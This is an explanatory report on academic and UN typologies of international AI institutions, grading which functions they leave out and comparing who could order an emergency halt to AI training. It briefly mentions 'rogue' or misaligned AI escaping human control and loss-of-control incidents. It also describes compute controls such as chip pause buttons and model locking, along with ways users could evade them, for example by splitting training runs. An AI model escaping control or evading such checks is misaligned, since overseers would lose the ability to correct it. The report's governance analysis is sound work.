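# What academic typologies of international AI institutions leave out

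## What are typologies of international AI institutions, and how were they made?

International AI institutions are the organisations, treaty bodies and standing forums through which governments, sometimes with companies and civil society groups, deal with artificial intelligence across borders. Most of those that scholars discuss exist only as proposals. A typology sorts these institutions, real or proposed, into a small number of types so that readers can see what each would do and compare them.

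The typologies followed a burst of proposals. In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international agency to oversee superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, and other writers proposed institutions modeled on existing bodies for climate science and civil aviation. Klein and Patrick recount this in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and observe that the search for one institution to do everything faded in less than a year. Proposals had multiplied in the meantime, and in 2023 Maas and Villalobos collected 49 of them for *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

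A function is a task that an institution performs, such as setting standards or monitoring compliance. An institutional model is a set of functions that a scholar assigns to one type of institution, and a precedent is an existing or past organisation on which the model is based. Maas and Villalobos use "model" and "function" slightly differently. They call a cluster of similar institutions a "model" and the purpose or role of that cluster its "function".

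### Functions and precedents

Sorting by function avoids the ambiguity of naming an existing institution as a model. Two people who both want "an IAEA for AI" may want quite different things, because the IAEA does several jobs. LawAI's review lists the agency, or some part of its work, under four different models: as a body that coordinates national policies, as an inspectorate, as the host of an early-warning convention for nuclear accidents, and as the keeper of a fuel bank that gives states conditional access to a technology.

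Functions also differ in which members they need. A scientific panel benefits from including every state, while some security arrangements may only work within a small coalition, as Klein and Patrick argue in the Carnegie Endowment paper. Someone who starts from functions can choose the membership for each one separately, whereas starting from a single organisation means adopting its membership along with its other features.

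The same few precedents recur in this literature. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for international flight and audits how governments, but not airlines, implement them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, assesses published climate research for its 195 member governments without recommending policies. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering, which many non-member states follow because they think doing so is in their interest. *The Nuclear Analogy in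 AI Governance Research* (2025), an overview of the literature, lists mostly the same institutions, along with health partnerships and arms control agreements.

### Two typologies from 2023

Ho, Barnhart and nine colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities in Britain, Canada and the United States published one early typology in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The paper starts with problems that a single government cannot handle well: unequal access to AI, conflicting national rules, misuse and accidents whose effects cross borders, and competition that tempts states to regulate less. From these it derives eight functions for international institutions, in two groups.

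- Science and technology: conduct or support AI safety research; build consensus on opportunities and risks; develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time); distribute it and enable access to it.
- Rulemaking and enforcement: set safety norms and standards; support their implementation; monitor compliance; control inputs such as models, data and compute, the processing power that AI systems need.

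Ho and colleagues then set the eight functions against four objectives in a grid and marked each square yes, no or maybe. They were tentative about the enforcement half. They marked monitoring compliance and controlling inputs yes only for managing geopolitical risk, and maybe for the safe development and use of AI.

Four models follow from these functions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess risks and opportunities, as the IPCC does for climate and similar panels do for biodiversity and the ozone layer. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and FATF. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers, engineers and computing power on the scale of CERN or ITER, the international fusion experiment.

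Ho and colleagues draw on an odd mix of precedents for the Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would acquire or develop advanced AI systems and spread access to them. For this role, they look to Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Because the Collaborative would also hold a dangerous technology, they add the IAEA's fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority, a body that was proposed after the Second World War to control nuclear activities internationally but was never created.

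Ho and colleagues base some details of their design on these precedents. They rank forms of monitoring by how far each intrudes on a state. Self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, intrudes least. FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) check whether governments have adopted the agreed rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them. Inspections of large data centres, partly like the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites, would intrude most. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. The design also borrows an incentive from ICAO. States keep out flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification, and they could likewise restrict imports of AI from countries that the Governance Organization had not certified.

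The paper raises doubts about every model. For instance, standard-setting may be too slow for the technology, and a Safety Project could pull researchers away from the companies that have the most advanced models. It describes its list of functions as non-exhaustive and adds, "nor do we argue that our institutional grouping is the most promising".

Maas and Villalobos instead collected existing proposals and classified them. They first distinguish five approaches to governing AI internationally. Governments can rely on national rules that reach abroad, apply existing international law, adapt existing institutions, create new institutions modeled on earlier ones, or invent something without a precedent. The review covers mainly the fourth approach and, to a lesser extent, the fifth. Most proposals in the sample therefore already had a precedent, which matters for interpreting the results.

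For each of seven models, they describe its functions, the examples that writers on AI commonly cite, promising examples those writers had hardly used, actual proposals, and criticisms. In total, they cover 35 common examples, 24 underexplored ones, and 49 proposals. The table below gives a selection of the examples.

| Model | Purpose | Common examples | Underexplored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
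| Scientific consensus-building | Give governments a shared base of knowledge | IPCC; the biodiversity panel IPBES | World Meteorological Organization |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bring governments' positions closer; set informal norms | OECD, G7, G20, treaty conferences | Codex Alimentarius Commission (food standards) |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules | World Trade Organization, ICAO, IMO, FATF | World Bank; a European programme on air pollution |
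| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent the making, spread or reckless use of a dangerous technology | IAEA safeguards (its inspection system); Nuclear Suppliers Group | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Keep incidents and new technologies from upsetting peace and stability | Financial Stability Board; UN disaster risk office | World Health Organization emergency alerts; 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents |
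| International joint research | Pool effort on a common problem | CERN, ITER, International Space Station | The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Share a technology with those who lack it | Gavi, Global Fund, IAEA fuel bank | Clearing-house of the Nagoya Protocol (genetic resources) |

The proposals are spread unevenly over the seven types. A table in *International AI institutions*, which summarises a slightly earlier version with 47 proposals, has 16 entries for the enforcement model, 11 for joint research and two for stabilisation and emergency response. The enforcement entries range from a registry of advanced chips to a UN-backed control agency that its proposers thought would be "functionally equivalent to a world government". A reader who knows an institution's type therefore knows what it is for, but little about how much power it would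 have. Maas and Villalobos also name some kinds of institution, including courts and military alliances, that they did not cover because few people had proposed them for AI.

The two typologies overlap more than their different methods suggest. LawAI's review includes all four bodies from Ho and colleagues and files them under five of its seven models, listing the Governance Organization twice. So when both typologies treat an expert panel or a standards body as a natural type, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be.

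Both appeared in the months after the first prominent calls for an AI agency, and their authors presented them as a start. But later writers kept using them and their precedents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still cites the seven models as the catalogue of what scholars have proposed, with the IAEA as a recurrent example of enforcement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) again draws lessons from the IAEA, the IPCC and the World Health Organization.

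### Schemes that followed

Governments and the UN were drawing up their own lists by the end of 2023. Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI in October, and it published its interim report less than two months later. The report proposed seven functions for international governance (UN, 2023). They include regularly assessing where AI is heading; harmonising standards and risk management; collaborating on data, computing capacity and talent; monitoring risks and coordinating emergency response; and developing binding accountability norms. The advisory body started from principles such as inclusivity and the public interest, and it left open whether separate institutions or a network should carry out the functions.

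Klein and Patrick reduced the functions under discussion to four: building scientific understanding, setting standards and harmonising regulation, sharing benefits, and promoting collective security. The last covers destabilising uses of AI by states and others, as well as preparation for existential risks. They foresee a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no shared authority above them, like the one that already exists for climate change. They expect no single body to perform any of the four functions alone.

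The Carnegie Endowment paper also tests the precedents, which, according to the paper, others had seldom done in any detail. It favors the IPCC's neutrality on policy because governments regulate AI so differently, but it finds the IPCC's timetable too slow. Assessments come out every six to seven years, after several rounds of drafting and review, and an AI report on that schedule would be out of date by the time it was published. The paper suggests several smaller panels and a function to monitor new dangers in real time.

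In *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety*, Leone De Castris and Thomas (2024) grouped what such an institution could do into technical research and cooperation, safeguards and evaluations, and support for policymaking. They drew on safety governance in neighbouring policy fields and on the new AI safety institutes of the UK and the United States, which are government bodies that test advanced models. They treated the functions as modules that governments could take up without founding a new organisation.

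*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), dated September 2024, is closer to a blueprint than a classification. It combines four institutions already under discussion, linking them through control of computing power. Governments would first regulate very large training runs at home, requiring risk assessments beforehand, reports on data-centre use and tests before release. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only states whose regimes the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The fourth institution, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, would carry out frontier training runs.

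Access to chips is the reason to join each of the four institutions. Belfield prefers nuclear models because the physical inputs look similar. The chip supply chain is, if anything, more concentrated, since many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear dual-use goods under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield explicitly assumes that progress at the frontier will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and concedes that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced that dependence.

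### International AI bodies at the end of 2026

Few of the proposed models had become institutions by the end of 2026. The UN advisory body's final report, released in September 2024, made seven recommendations for closing gaps in existing arrangements (*Governing AI for Humanity press release*, 2024). In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which correspond roughly to the scientific and political consensus-building models. National safety institutes work together in an international network. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) treats as still taking shape. Older organisations such as the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union run AI programmes alongside their other work.

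## Which functions and risks do the typologies leave out?

These typologies discuss crises and conflict as well as cooperation, although model names like "commission", "collaborative" and "joint research" could suggest that they cover only cooperation. Most of the matters that seem to be missing do appear somewhere in the texts, but often only in a single line or in a summary of someone else's proposal.

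Eight matters are worth checking, because an international agency for dangerous AI would probably face all of them sooner or later:

- emergency halts, meaning orders to stop a training run or withdraw a deployed system at short notice
- crisis communication between governments
- verification, or checks that other parties can trust on whether a state or company keeps to an agreed limit
- the handling of secret or hazardous information
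- rules for militaries
- compensation for victims of harm that crosses borders
- the settlement of disputes about the rules
- AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction

### Grades of omission

A function described as "missing" from a typology may be absent from the paper, mentioned in only half a sentence, or deliberately set aside. This report uses five grades to distinguish these cases.

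- Absent: the text has no passage on the matter.
- Mentioned: the matter comes up in passing, perhaps as a risk or as a feature of someone else's proposal, but the authors do not make it a task of any institution in their own scheme.
- Named: the authors list it as a task, without powers or a procedure.
- Worked out: the text sets out who decides, what triggers a decision and what members must then do.
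- Out of scope: the authors state that they do not cover the matter.

In 2013 Wilson suggested a treaty on emerging technologies with a standing body of experts. If the experts found reasonable grounds for concern about a line of research, states would have to regulate it or prohibit it temporarily. LawAI's review summarises the proposal in two sentences, which is enough to go beyond naming a function and specify who decides, what triggers action and what states must then do. A typology that only listed "emergency measures" among an agency's tasks would leave out all three.

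### Three typologies, graded

The table applies the grades to two academic typologies and an official one, the December 2023 interim version of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*. The UN body divided its functions into 15 subfunctions, and several entries come from that list. In the LawAI column, a matter counts as named if Maas and Villalobos include it in their own description of a model, and as mentioned if it appears only as a feature of one of the 49 proposals.

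| Matter | Ho and colleagues | LawAI | UN AI Advisory Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency halts | Absent. The nearest passage is a footnote with "accident-response" as a research topic | Mentioned. One proposed body could "halt their use altogether if necessary" | Named. "Off-switches and other stabilization measures" |
| Crisis communication | Absent | Named. Early warning and coordinated response belong to the stabilisation model | Named. "Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response" |
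| Verification | Named. Audits, evaluations and licences, under "Monitor compliance" | Named. "Monitoring and verification mechanisms", under the enforcement model | Named. "Oversight and verification schemes where appropriate" |
| Secret and hazardous information | Mentioned. Inspections "could compromise state secrets to the benefit of adversaries" | Mentioned. One proposal could be "less vulnerable to proliferation of industry secrets" | Named. Information sharing that respects "commercial and national security information" |
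| Militaries | Mentioned. Agreements to "restrict military AI development" | Mentioned. One proposal has "an inspection regime in particular for military AI" | Mentioned. Machines that target people on their own cross a "red line" |
| Compensation | Absent | Absent | Named. "Liability schemes/regimes" |
| Disputes | Absent | Out of scope. Arbitral and dispute settlement bodies are on the list of models not covered | Named. "Dispute resolution mechanisms" |
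| AI agents | Mentioned. "Resilience to misused or misaligned AI systems" | Mentioned. One proposed agency would trace those responsible for "rogue" AI | Mentioned. "The possibility of rogue AI escaping control" |

Of the 24 entries, five are absent, nine are mentioned, nine are named and one is out of scope. None is worked out. Four of the five absences are in Ho and colleagues' typology, and six of the nine named tasks are in the UN body's. The claim that these matters are missing therefore fits the first typology fairly well and the second hardly at all.

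Ho and colleagues describe procedures for scientific assessment, such as how member states nominate experts to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and how scientists and government representatives approve its key documents line by line. They describe no comparable procedure for handling an accident or a dispute. Maas and Villalobos, who reviewed other people's proposals, found that "most of the time proposals are vague" about the features that an institution would need.

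### Emergencies and halts

Emergency response is the clearest case of a function that scholars noticed but left undeveloped. LawAI's review treats it as a separate model with three tasks: finding weaknesses that could lead to accidents, warning of emergencies and coordinating the response, and stabilising relations between states to prevent unintended war. The review describes only two proposals under this model. Pauwels's Global Foresight Observatory would help governments prepare for the effects of new technologies. The Geotechnology Stability Board, proposed by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, would coordinate national regulators, stop companies from moving to lax jurisdictions and censor uploads of highly dangerous models. As the review summarises them, neither includes a procedure for the first hours of an emergency. Because there were so few proposals, Maas and Villalobos had hardly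 any published criticism to report. They suggested some themselves, including that international institutions might be far too slow to counter a misaligned system already in use.

There is more interest in emergencies than the number of proposals under the stabilisation model suggests, because each model groups institutions by their main purpose. Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency would give early notice of emergencies, but it appears under enforcement. So does Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's proposed watchdog, which could halt unlawful attempts at artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Chowdhury's body for generative AI, which would have the power to stop companies from using an AI model, appears under coordination.

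The UN advisory body included off-switches in its list, but only in a single line. It also gave every subfunction a possible timeframe, with 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment and regular meetings of interested parties, and 36 months for enforcement, emergency response and verification. All six of its tasks named in the table belong to subfunctions with the 36-month timeframe. The scientific panel and global dialogue that the General Assembly created in 2025 correspond to the subfunctions with shorter timeframes.

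Researchers have since given emergencies more attention. Chatham House (2026) examined how rules and institutions emerged from earlier crises, such as the Chernobyl disaster and the financial crash of 2007–08, and concluded that this works best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends connecting incident reports to emergency response and points to the multinational exercises that health authorities hold to test their arrangements before an outbreak. The most detailed scheme, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), matches classes of incident in which people lose control of an AI system to proportionate responses. It does not discuss international coordination, which the paper lists among its most significant limitations. The paper expects that an incident involving many copies of a system would almost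 certainly spread across borders.

### Verification and accountability

Verification is the only topic all three typologies name. Ho and colleagues cover it with two functions, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, although both get only a "maybe" for safety in the paper's grid.

A function that a typology names can still depend on technology that isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this point about four proposals, including those of Ho and colleagues and Belfield, and one for a "Global Compute Pause Button". All four rely on tools such as meters on chips, or cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, which "do not yet exist at governance grade". The gap in verification is therefore partly technical, whereas a typology could specify who may call an emergency meeting without any new technology.

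Accountability is the seventh function in the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report. The body's press release described it as developing "binding accountability norms", but the report is more tentative. The body could not rule out that binding norms and enforcement would be necessary, and it expected non-binding norms to play a part too, alone or alongside binding ones. It also thought that states could report on their own conduct, as they already do on human rights, and that global forums could help resolve disputes, as the World Trade Organization does. The report does not specify which disputes such a forum could hear or what would follow from a ruling.

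### Militaries and AI agents

None of the three typologies does more than mention militaries or AI agents. Ho and colleagues bring up military AI as something states might agree to restrict in return for access to advanced civilian systems. The UN body objects to weapons that select and attack people on their own and refers to the talks about them under a treaty on conventional weapons. It does not say whether the rest of its scheme would apply to armed forces.

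Other schemes explicitly leave out military uses. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) restricted their design for international governance to civilian AI, with militaries "out of scope". The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) suggests separating AI for public goods, such as climate modelling, from commercial and military uses, partly because governments might agree sooner on narrow topics. A stated exclusion is easier to deal with than a passing mention, because readers at least know that the rules for military AI must come from elsewhere.

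The typologies cover the dangers of AI agents much more than the legal questions these agents raise. All three include institutions meant to prevent misaligned or "rogue" systems, detect them or limit the damage they do. Only Chesterman's agency comes close to addressing responsibility, since LawAI's summary says it would develop forensic methods to identify the people behind such a system. The texts do not discuss how a rule for states and companies would apply when a system does something harmful that nobody told it to do.

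### What Maas and Villalobos did not cover

Maas and Villalobos were open about their omissions. LawAI's review lists 13 further kinds of institution that it does not address. Four of these bear on the eight matters:

- international courts and tribunals, such as the International Criminal Court
- arbitral and dispute settlement bodies, such as the International Court of Justice and the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization
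- organisations for relief after disasters, such as the World Food Programme and the International Committee of the Red Cross
- military alliances, such as NATO

The rest of the list ranges from campaigning organisations to oil cartels, and it partly overlaps with the seven models. The World Bank, for instance, is on the list of uncovered institutions but is also given as an "underexplored" example of policy coordination. The review also reports a proposal by Nemitz that includes an international court to enforce an AI treaty.

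The review also does not classify treaties that create no organisation, though it mentions some in its directions for further research, including proposals to restrict autonomous weapons. This leaves much of the debate about military AI out of the classification. Maas and Villalobos also call on scholars to fill a gap in research on how to adjudicate conflicts between the parties to an AI treaty.

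Compensation is not among the review's seven models or the 13 kinds of institution it lists as not covered. Disaster relief is the nearest entry on that list, but an aid agency feeds and shelters people without deciding who owes them money. The body of the review refers once to state responsibility, the rules on when conduct counts as a state's own and what the state then owes. It cites these rules as an example of existing law that some scholars consider sufficient for AI, and doesn't discuss payment to victims. A later researcher could start from that list to study courts and arbitration, but nothing in the review would prompt anyone to look into compensation.

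One proposal that the review covers does mention liability. Trager and colleagues describe their approach as extending "a standards, licensing, and liability regime to the global level". LawAI's summary of the proposal explains how an international body would certify jurisdictions and how trade barriers would put pressure on those without a certificate. It does not mention liability. The omission is understandable in a one-paragraph summary, but it shows that a typology can leave out part of a proposal it covers.

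Soon afterwards, in May 2024, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination observed that there was no internationally coordinated route to redress for AI harms, apart from voluntary monitoring of incidents. It considered a committee that would receive complaints once people had exhausted the remedies in their own country. Although two typologies omit compensation, legal scholars have meanwhile been debating it, without much reference to the typologies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports substantial support for schemes that pay victims without proof of fault, and a dispute over whether governments or an international body should back them.

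### How firm the grades are

Several grades depend on judgement calls. The most important is the decision to count proposals within LawAI's review only as mentions. If they counted as part of the typology, Wilson's treaty would raise the grade for halts to "worked out", at least in outline. The grade for disputes would also rise, because Gutierrez's proposal includes an arbitration board to hear complaints from member states and from developers who contest an alert about their system.

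Some of the UN entries are generous. An "off-switch" could be a technical device rather than an authority to order a halt. "Liability schemes" would settle who must pay, which is only part of compensating someone, so a stricter reader might grade that entry "mentioned". The entry for Ho and colleagues on information could be graded higher, because they suggest dividing up information, controlling access to models and reviewing research internally at their AI Safety Project. But those measures mainly protect companies' models, and state secrets get only one sentence and a parenthesis, so "mentioned" seems right for the topic as a whole.

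People also sort the same material differently. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, assessed 17 institutions and other mechanisms from the UN interim report and the academic literature, and grouped them under research, access, risk monitoring, accountability and coordination. They put the World Trade Organization's dispute system under accountability and the Financial Stability Board under risk monitoring. They did not give a separate group to emergency response, which is part of a function in the UN report.

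The three texts are a small sample, all from 2023, and they are not independent of one another. The UN body drew its subfunctions partly from a survey of existing research. The texts and related papers also share contributors. Ho, Trager and Carnegie worked on both Ho and colleagues and Trager and colleagues, and Villalobos co-wrote the latter paper and LawAI's review. At least five contributors to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* were members of the UN advisory body. Bremmer was also a member, and one of the two stabilisation proposals in LawAI's review is partly his. Both that review and the UN list include emergency response, perhaps partly because of his idea.

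## Who could order an emergency halt to AI training or deployment?

A national government can order companies within its jurisdiction to stop training or offering an AI system, and a US order in June 2026 led to two models going offline worldwide. Internationally, only the UN Security Council can bind nearly every state to such a decision, and any of its five permanent members can veto it. The World Health Organization (WHO), a frequent model for proposals on AI emergencies, can declare an emergency and give advice but cannot order a halt.

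The phrase "emergency powers" covers four different powers, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- declaring an emergency, which is an official finding that a situation needs an exceptional response
- recommending measures, which governments or companies may ignore
- ordering a halt, which creates a legal duty to stop
- enforcing the halt against someone who refuses, for instance through sanctions, seizure of equipment or force

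Few international organisations hold more than the first two.

| Body | Declare | Recommend | Order | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Director-General | Director-General | Nobody | Nobody |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Board of Governors, by finding a breach | Board of Governors | Board refers the case to the Security Council | Board can cut off aid; the General Conference can suspend membership rights if the Board recommends it |
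| UN Security Council | Yes | Yes | Yes | Member states, on the Council's decision |
| National aviation authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its own airspace | Yes, in its own airspace |

Aviation shows how a worldwide halt can happen without a world authority. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The International Civil Aviation Organization has no power to ground a type of aircraft. The regulators also lifted their bans separately, with the United States doing so in November 2020, but Chinese airlines carried no passengers on the aircraft until January 2023.

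### What the WHO can do

The WHO's powers come from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every state. The procedure has six steps:

1. A government that learns of a potentially serious outbreak assesses it within 48 hours. If the outbreak could be an international emergency, the government notifies the WHO within another 24 hours.
2. The WHO's Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, and the affected country can present its views.
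3. The committee advises on whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through international spread and may need a coordinated response.
4. The Director-General decides. The committee's advice is not binding, and in July 2022 the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee opposed it.
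5. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.
6. Each government decides whether to follow them. A government that restricts international traffic more severely has to give the WHO its reasons.

In the case of Covid-19, it took 30 days to get from the first report to a declaration.

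| Date | Event | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The WHO's China office finds a public notice from Wuhan about cases of pneumonia | 0 |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for information | 1 |
| 3 January | China gives the WHO details of the cases | 3 |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | 13 |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets and is divided; no declaration follows | 22–23 |
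| 30 January | The committee meets again and the Director-General declares an emergency | 30 |
| 11 March | The Director-General calls the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal effect | 71 |

An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January. A more decisive committee would therefore have saved about a week, but it took the first three weeks to find out what was happening. The declaration also did not control what governments did next. The committee advised against travel restrictions on 30 January, and the next day the United States announced a ban on most foreign travellers from China.

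After the COVID-19 pandemic, governments amended the regulations to strengthen the alert system, but they kept the power to give orders for themselves. The amendments, adopted in 2024 and in effect since September 2025, add a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The Director-General decides when to declare one, but the recommendations that follow are still only advice. The United States rejected the amendments. A separate pandemic agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, explicitly states that the WHO gains no authority to impose travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns.

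### The Security Council and its veto

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council find that a situation threatens international peace, demand provisional measures, impose sanctions and authorise force. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, and it then binds every UN member. To halt a training run, the Council would normally address its order to the state where the run was taking place, and that state would have to stop the company.

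The UN Security Council has already ordered a halt to a technical programme. In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran's nuclear activities to the Council. Almost six months later, on 31 July, the Council used its Chapter VII powers to demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment within a month. Iran kept enriching, and the Council imposed sanctions in December.

The veto is an even larger obstacle for AI, because the United States and China host most of the companies that train the most capable models. The Council could act against a project in a country that has no veto and no protector with one, but it could hardly act against a leading American or Chinese developer. Nindler's proposal for an international enforcement agency, which LawAI's review covers, has the same problem because it would rely on Chapter VII to authorise force in extreme cases.

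### Three proposals for stopping AI work

Three proposals from 2025 go further than the typologies in describing how a halt might work. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by a World Internet Conference expert group, recommends that states be able to act together to suspend hazardous research and halt dangerous deployments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would build limits into AI chips and the rules for selling them. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

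| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Voting rule | Means of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference group | A potentially catastrophic or strategic risk | Not specified | Not specified | States jointly suspend research and deployments, and restrict flows of money and technology |
| Compute Pause Button | Training above a compute limit, for example 10<sup>25</sup> operations | A national regulator or treaty body that issues licences | Several parties might have to approve a model's release jointly | Chips stop without a licence; locked models do not run without a key |
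| Draft superintelligence agreement | Training above a limit, or worrying signs in a monitored run | A technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors | Consensus for the council's own decisions; each member can veto the technical body | Refusal of approval, pause orders, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

The World Internet Conference group takes the WHO's Emergency Committee as its precedent for a joint suspension. The precedent is a poor match because the committee only advises, and neither it nor the Director-General can suspend research or freeze funds. The group also envisages a UN platform for AI with a mandate from the General Assembly and some authority over implementation. But the Assembly cannot itself require states to halt AI work, so a binding halt would need a treaty. The group does suggest that conventions could gradually create obligations. Without a treaty, a "joint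 suspension" would mean each government agreeing to use its own powers at the same time as the others.

Al Ramiah and colleagues rely more on hardware than on orders to halt. Under their licensing scheme, a chip may perform a set number of operations, then shuts down or slows sharply until an authority renews its licence. The chip needs no internet connection for this. They point out that Intel already activates some features of its processors remotely.

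Expiring licences also halt work when the decision-makers cannot agree, because work can continue only if they renew the licence. If stopping work requires an order instead, it continues during a deadlock. Halting by default is useful if the danger is real, but it also gives whoever controls renewals a way to obstruct a rival.

The equipment is not ready, though. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect a firmware version could be available within about a year, but a well-resourced user might tamper with it. Sealed hardware would be harder to defeat but take several years to develop. Someone could also split a large training run into smaller runs that each stay within the limit. Model locking, another part of the scheme, encrypts a trained model so that it runs only on authorised chips. It could delay a release, but the developer could still use the model internally.

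A compute limit works best for halting training before a model becomes dangerous. The Pause Button would stop a training run because of its size, regardless of the model's properties. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer this to tests for dangerous capabilities, since tests miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. An expert panel would revise the limit as better algorithms made smaller runs more capable. However, the limit would not apply if a small model already in use began to cause harm, and an authority would have to decide separately to withhold licences.

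### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their November 2025 draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. Its emergency powers would therefore add to a ban already in force.

The ban covers training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly less than developers used for some models near the frontier in 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Models that predate the agreement could be trained further with up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. States would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen of these chips cost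 about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because, on past trends, the computing needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, initially with only two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the director-general of a technical body, which would handle daily decisions. The draft offers several ways to stop AI work:

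- Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve a monitored run in writing before it begins.
- The technical body can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".
- A state that discovers an illegal run must halt and report it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval.
- The director-general can change the compute limits at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.
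- As a last resort, states can take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

Either country can block a training run before it starts by withholding approval, but its veto can also keep a run going once it has started. The technical body orders pauses, and each Council member can veto that body's decisions. Read literally, the draft would let China cancel a pause on a Chinese run and the United States cancel one on an American run. The other country could then complain, seek sanctions or take Protective Actions. It could not count on an inspection of a suspected secret site, because both members must agree to one.

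Other countries would have much less say. They could propose amendments, but the Council, which at first would consist of two governments, could amend the agreement by itself. Scher and colleagues defend the small membership as a way to keep decisions fast and reflect where power over AI lies. They expect the Council to grow, though the draft sets no rule for when it must.

The clause on Protective Actions is legally the weakest part. It relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disputed whether a state may strike before an attack, and a training run is further from an armed attack than most of the cases they debate. Parties could promise not to retaliate against one another, but they could not waive the rights of a country outside the agreement, and the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. To limit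 abuse, the draft requires a strike to be necessary and proportionate, the attacker to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the Council to review the action afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, an attacker with a seat on it could block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They sketch a path that begins with joint US–Chinese declarations and information exchanges, moves to advance notice of large training runs, and only later reaches binding limits.

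### The US order of June 2026

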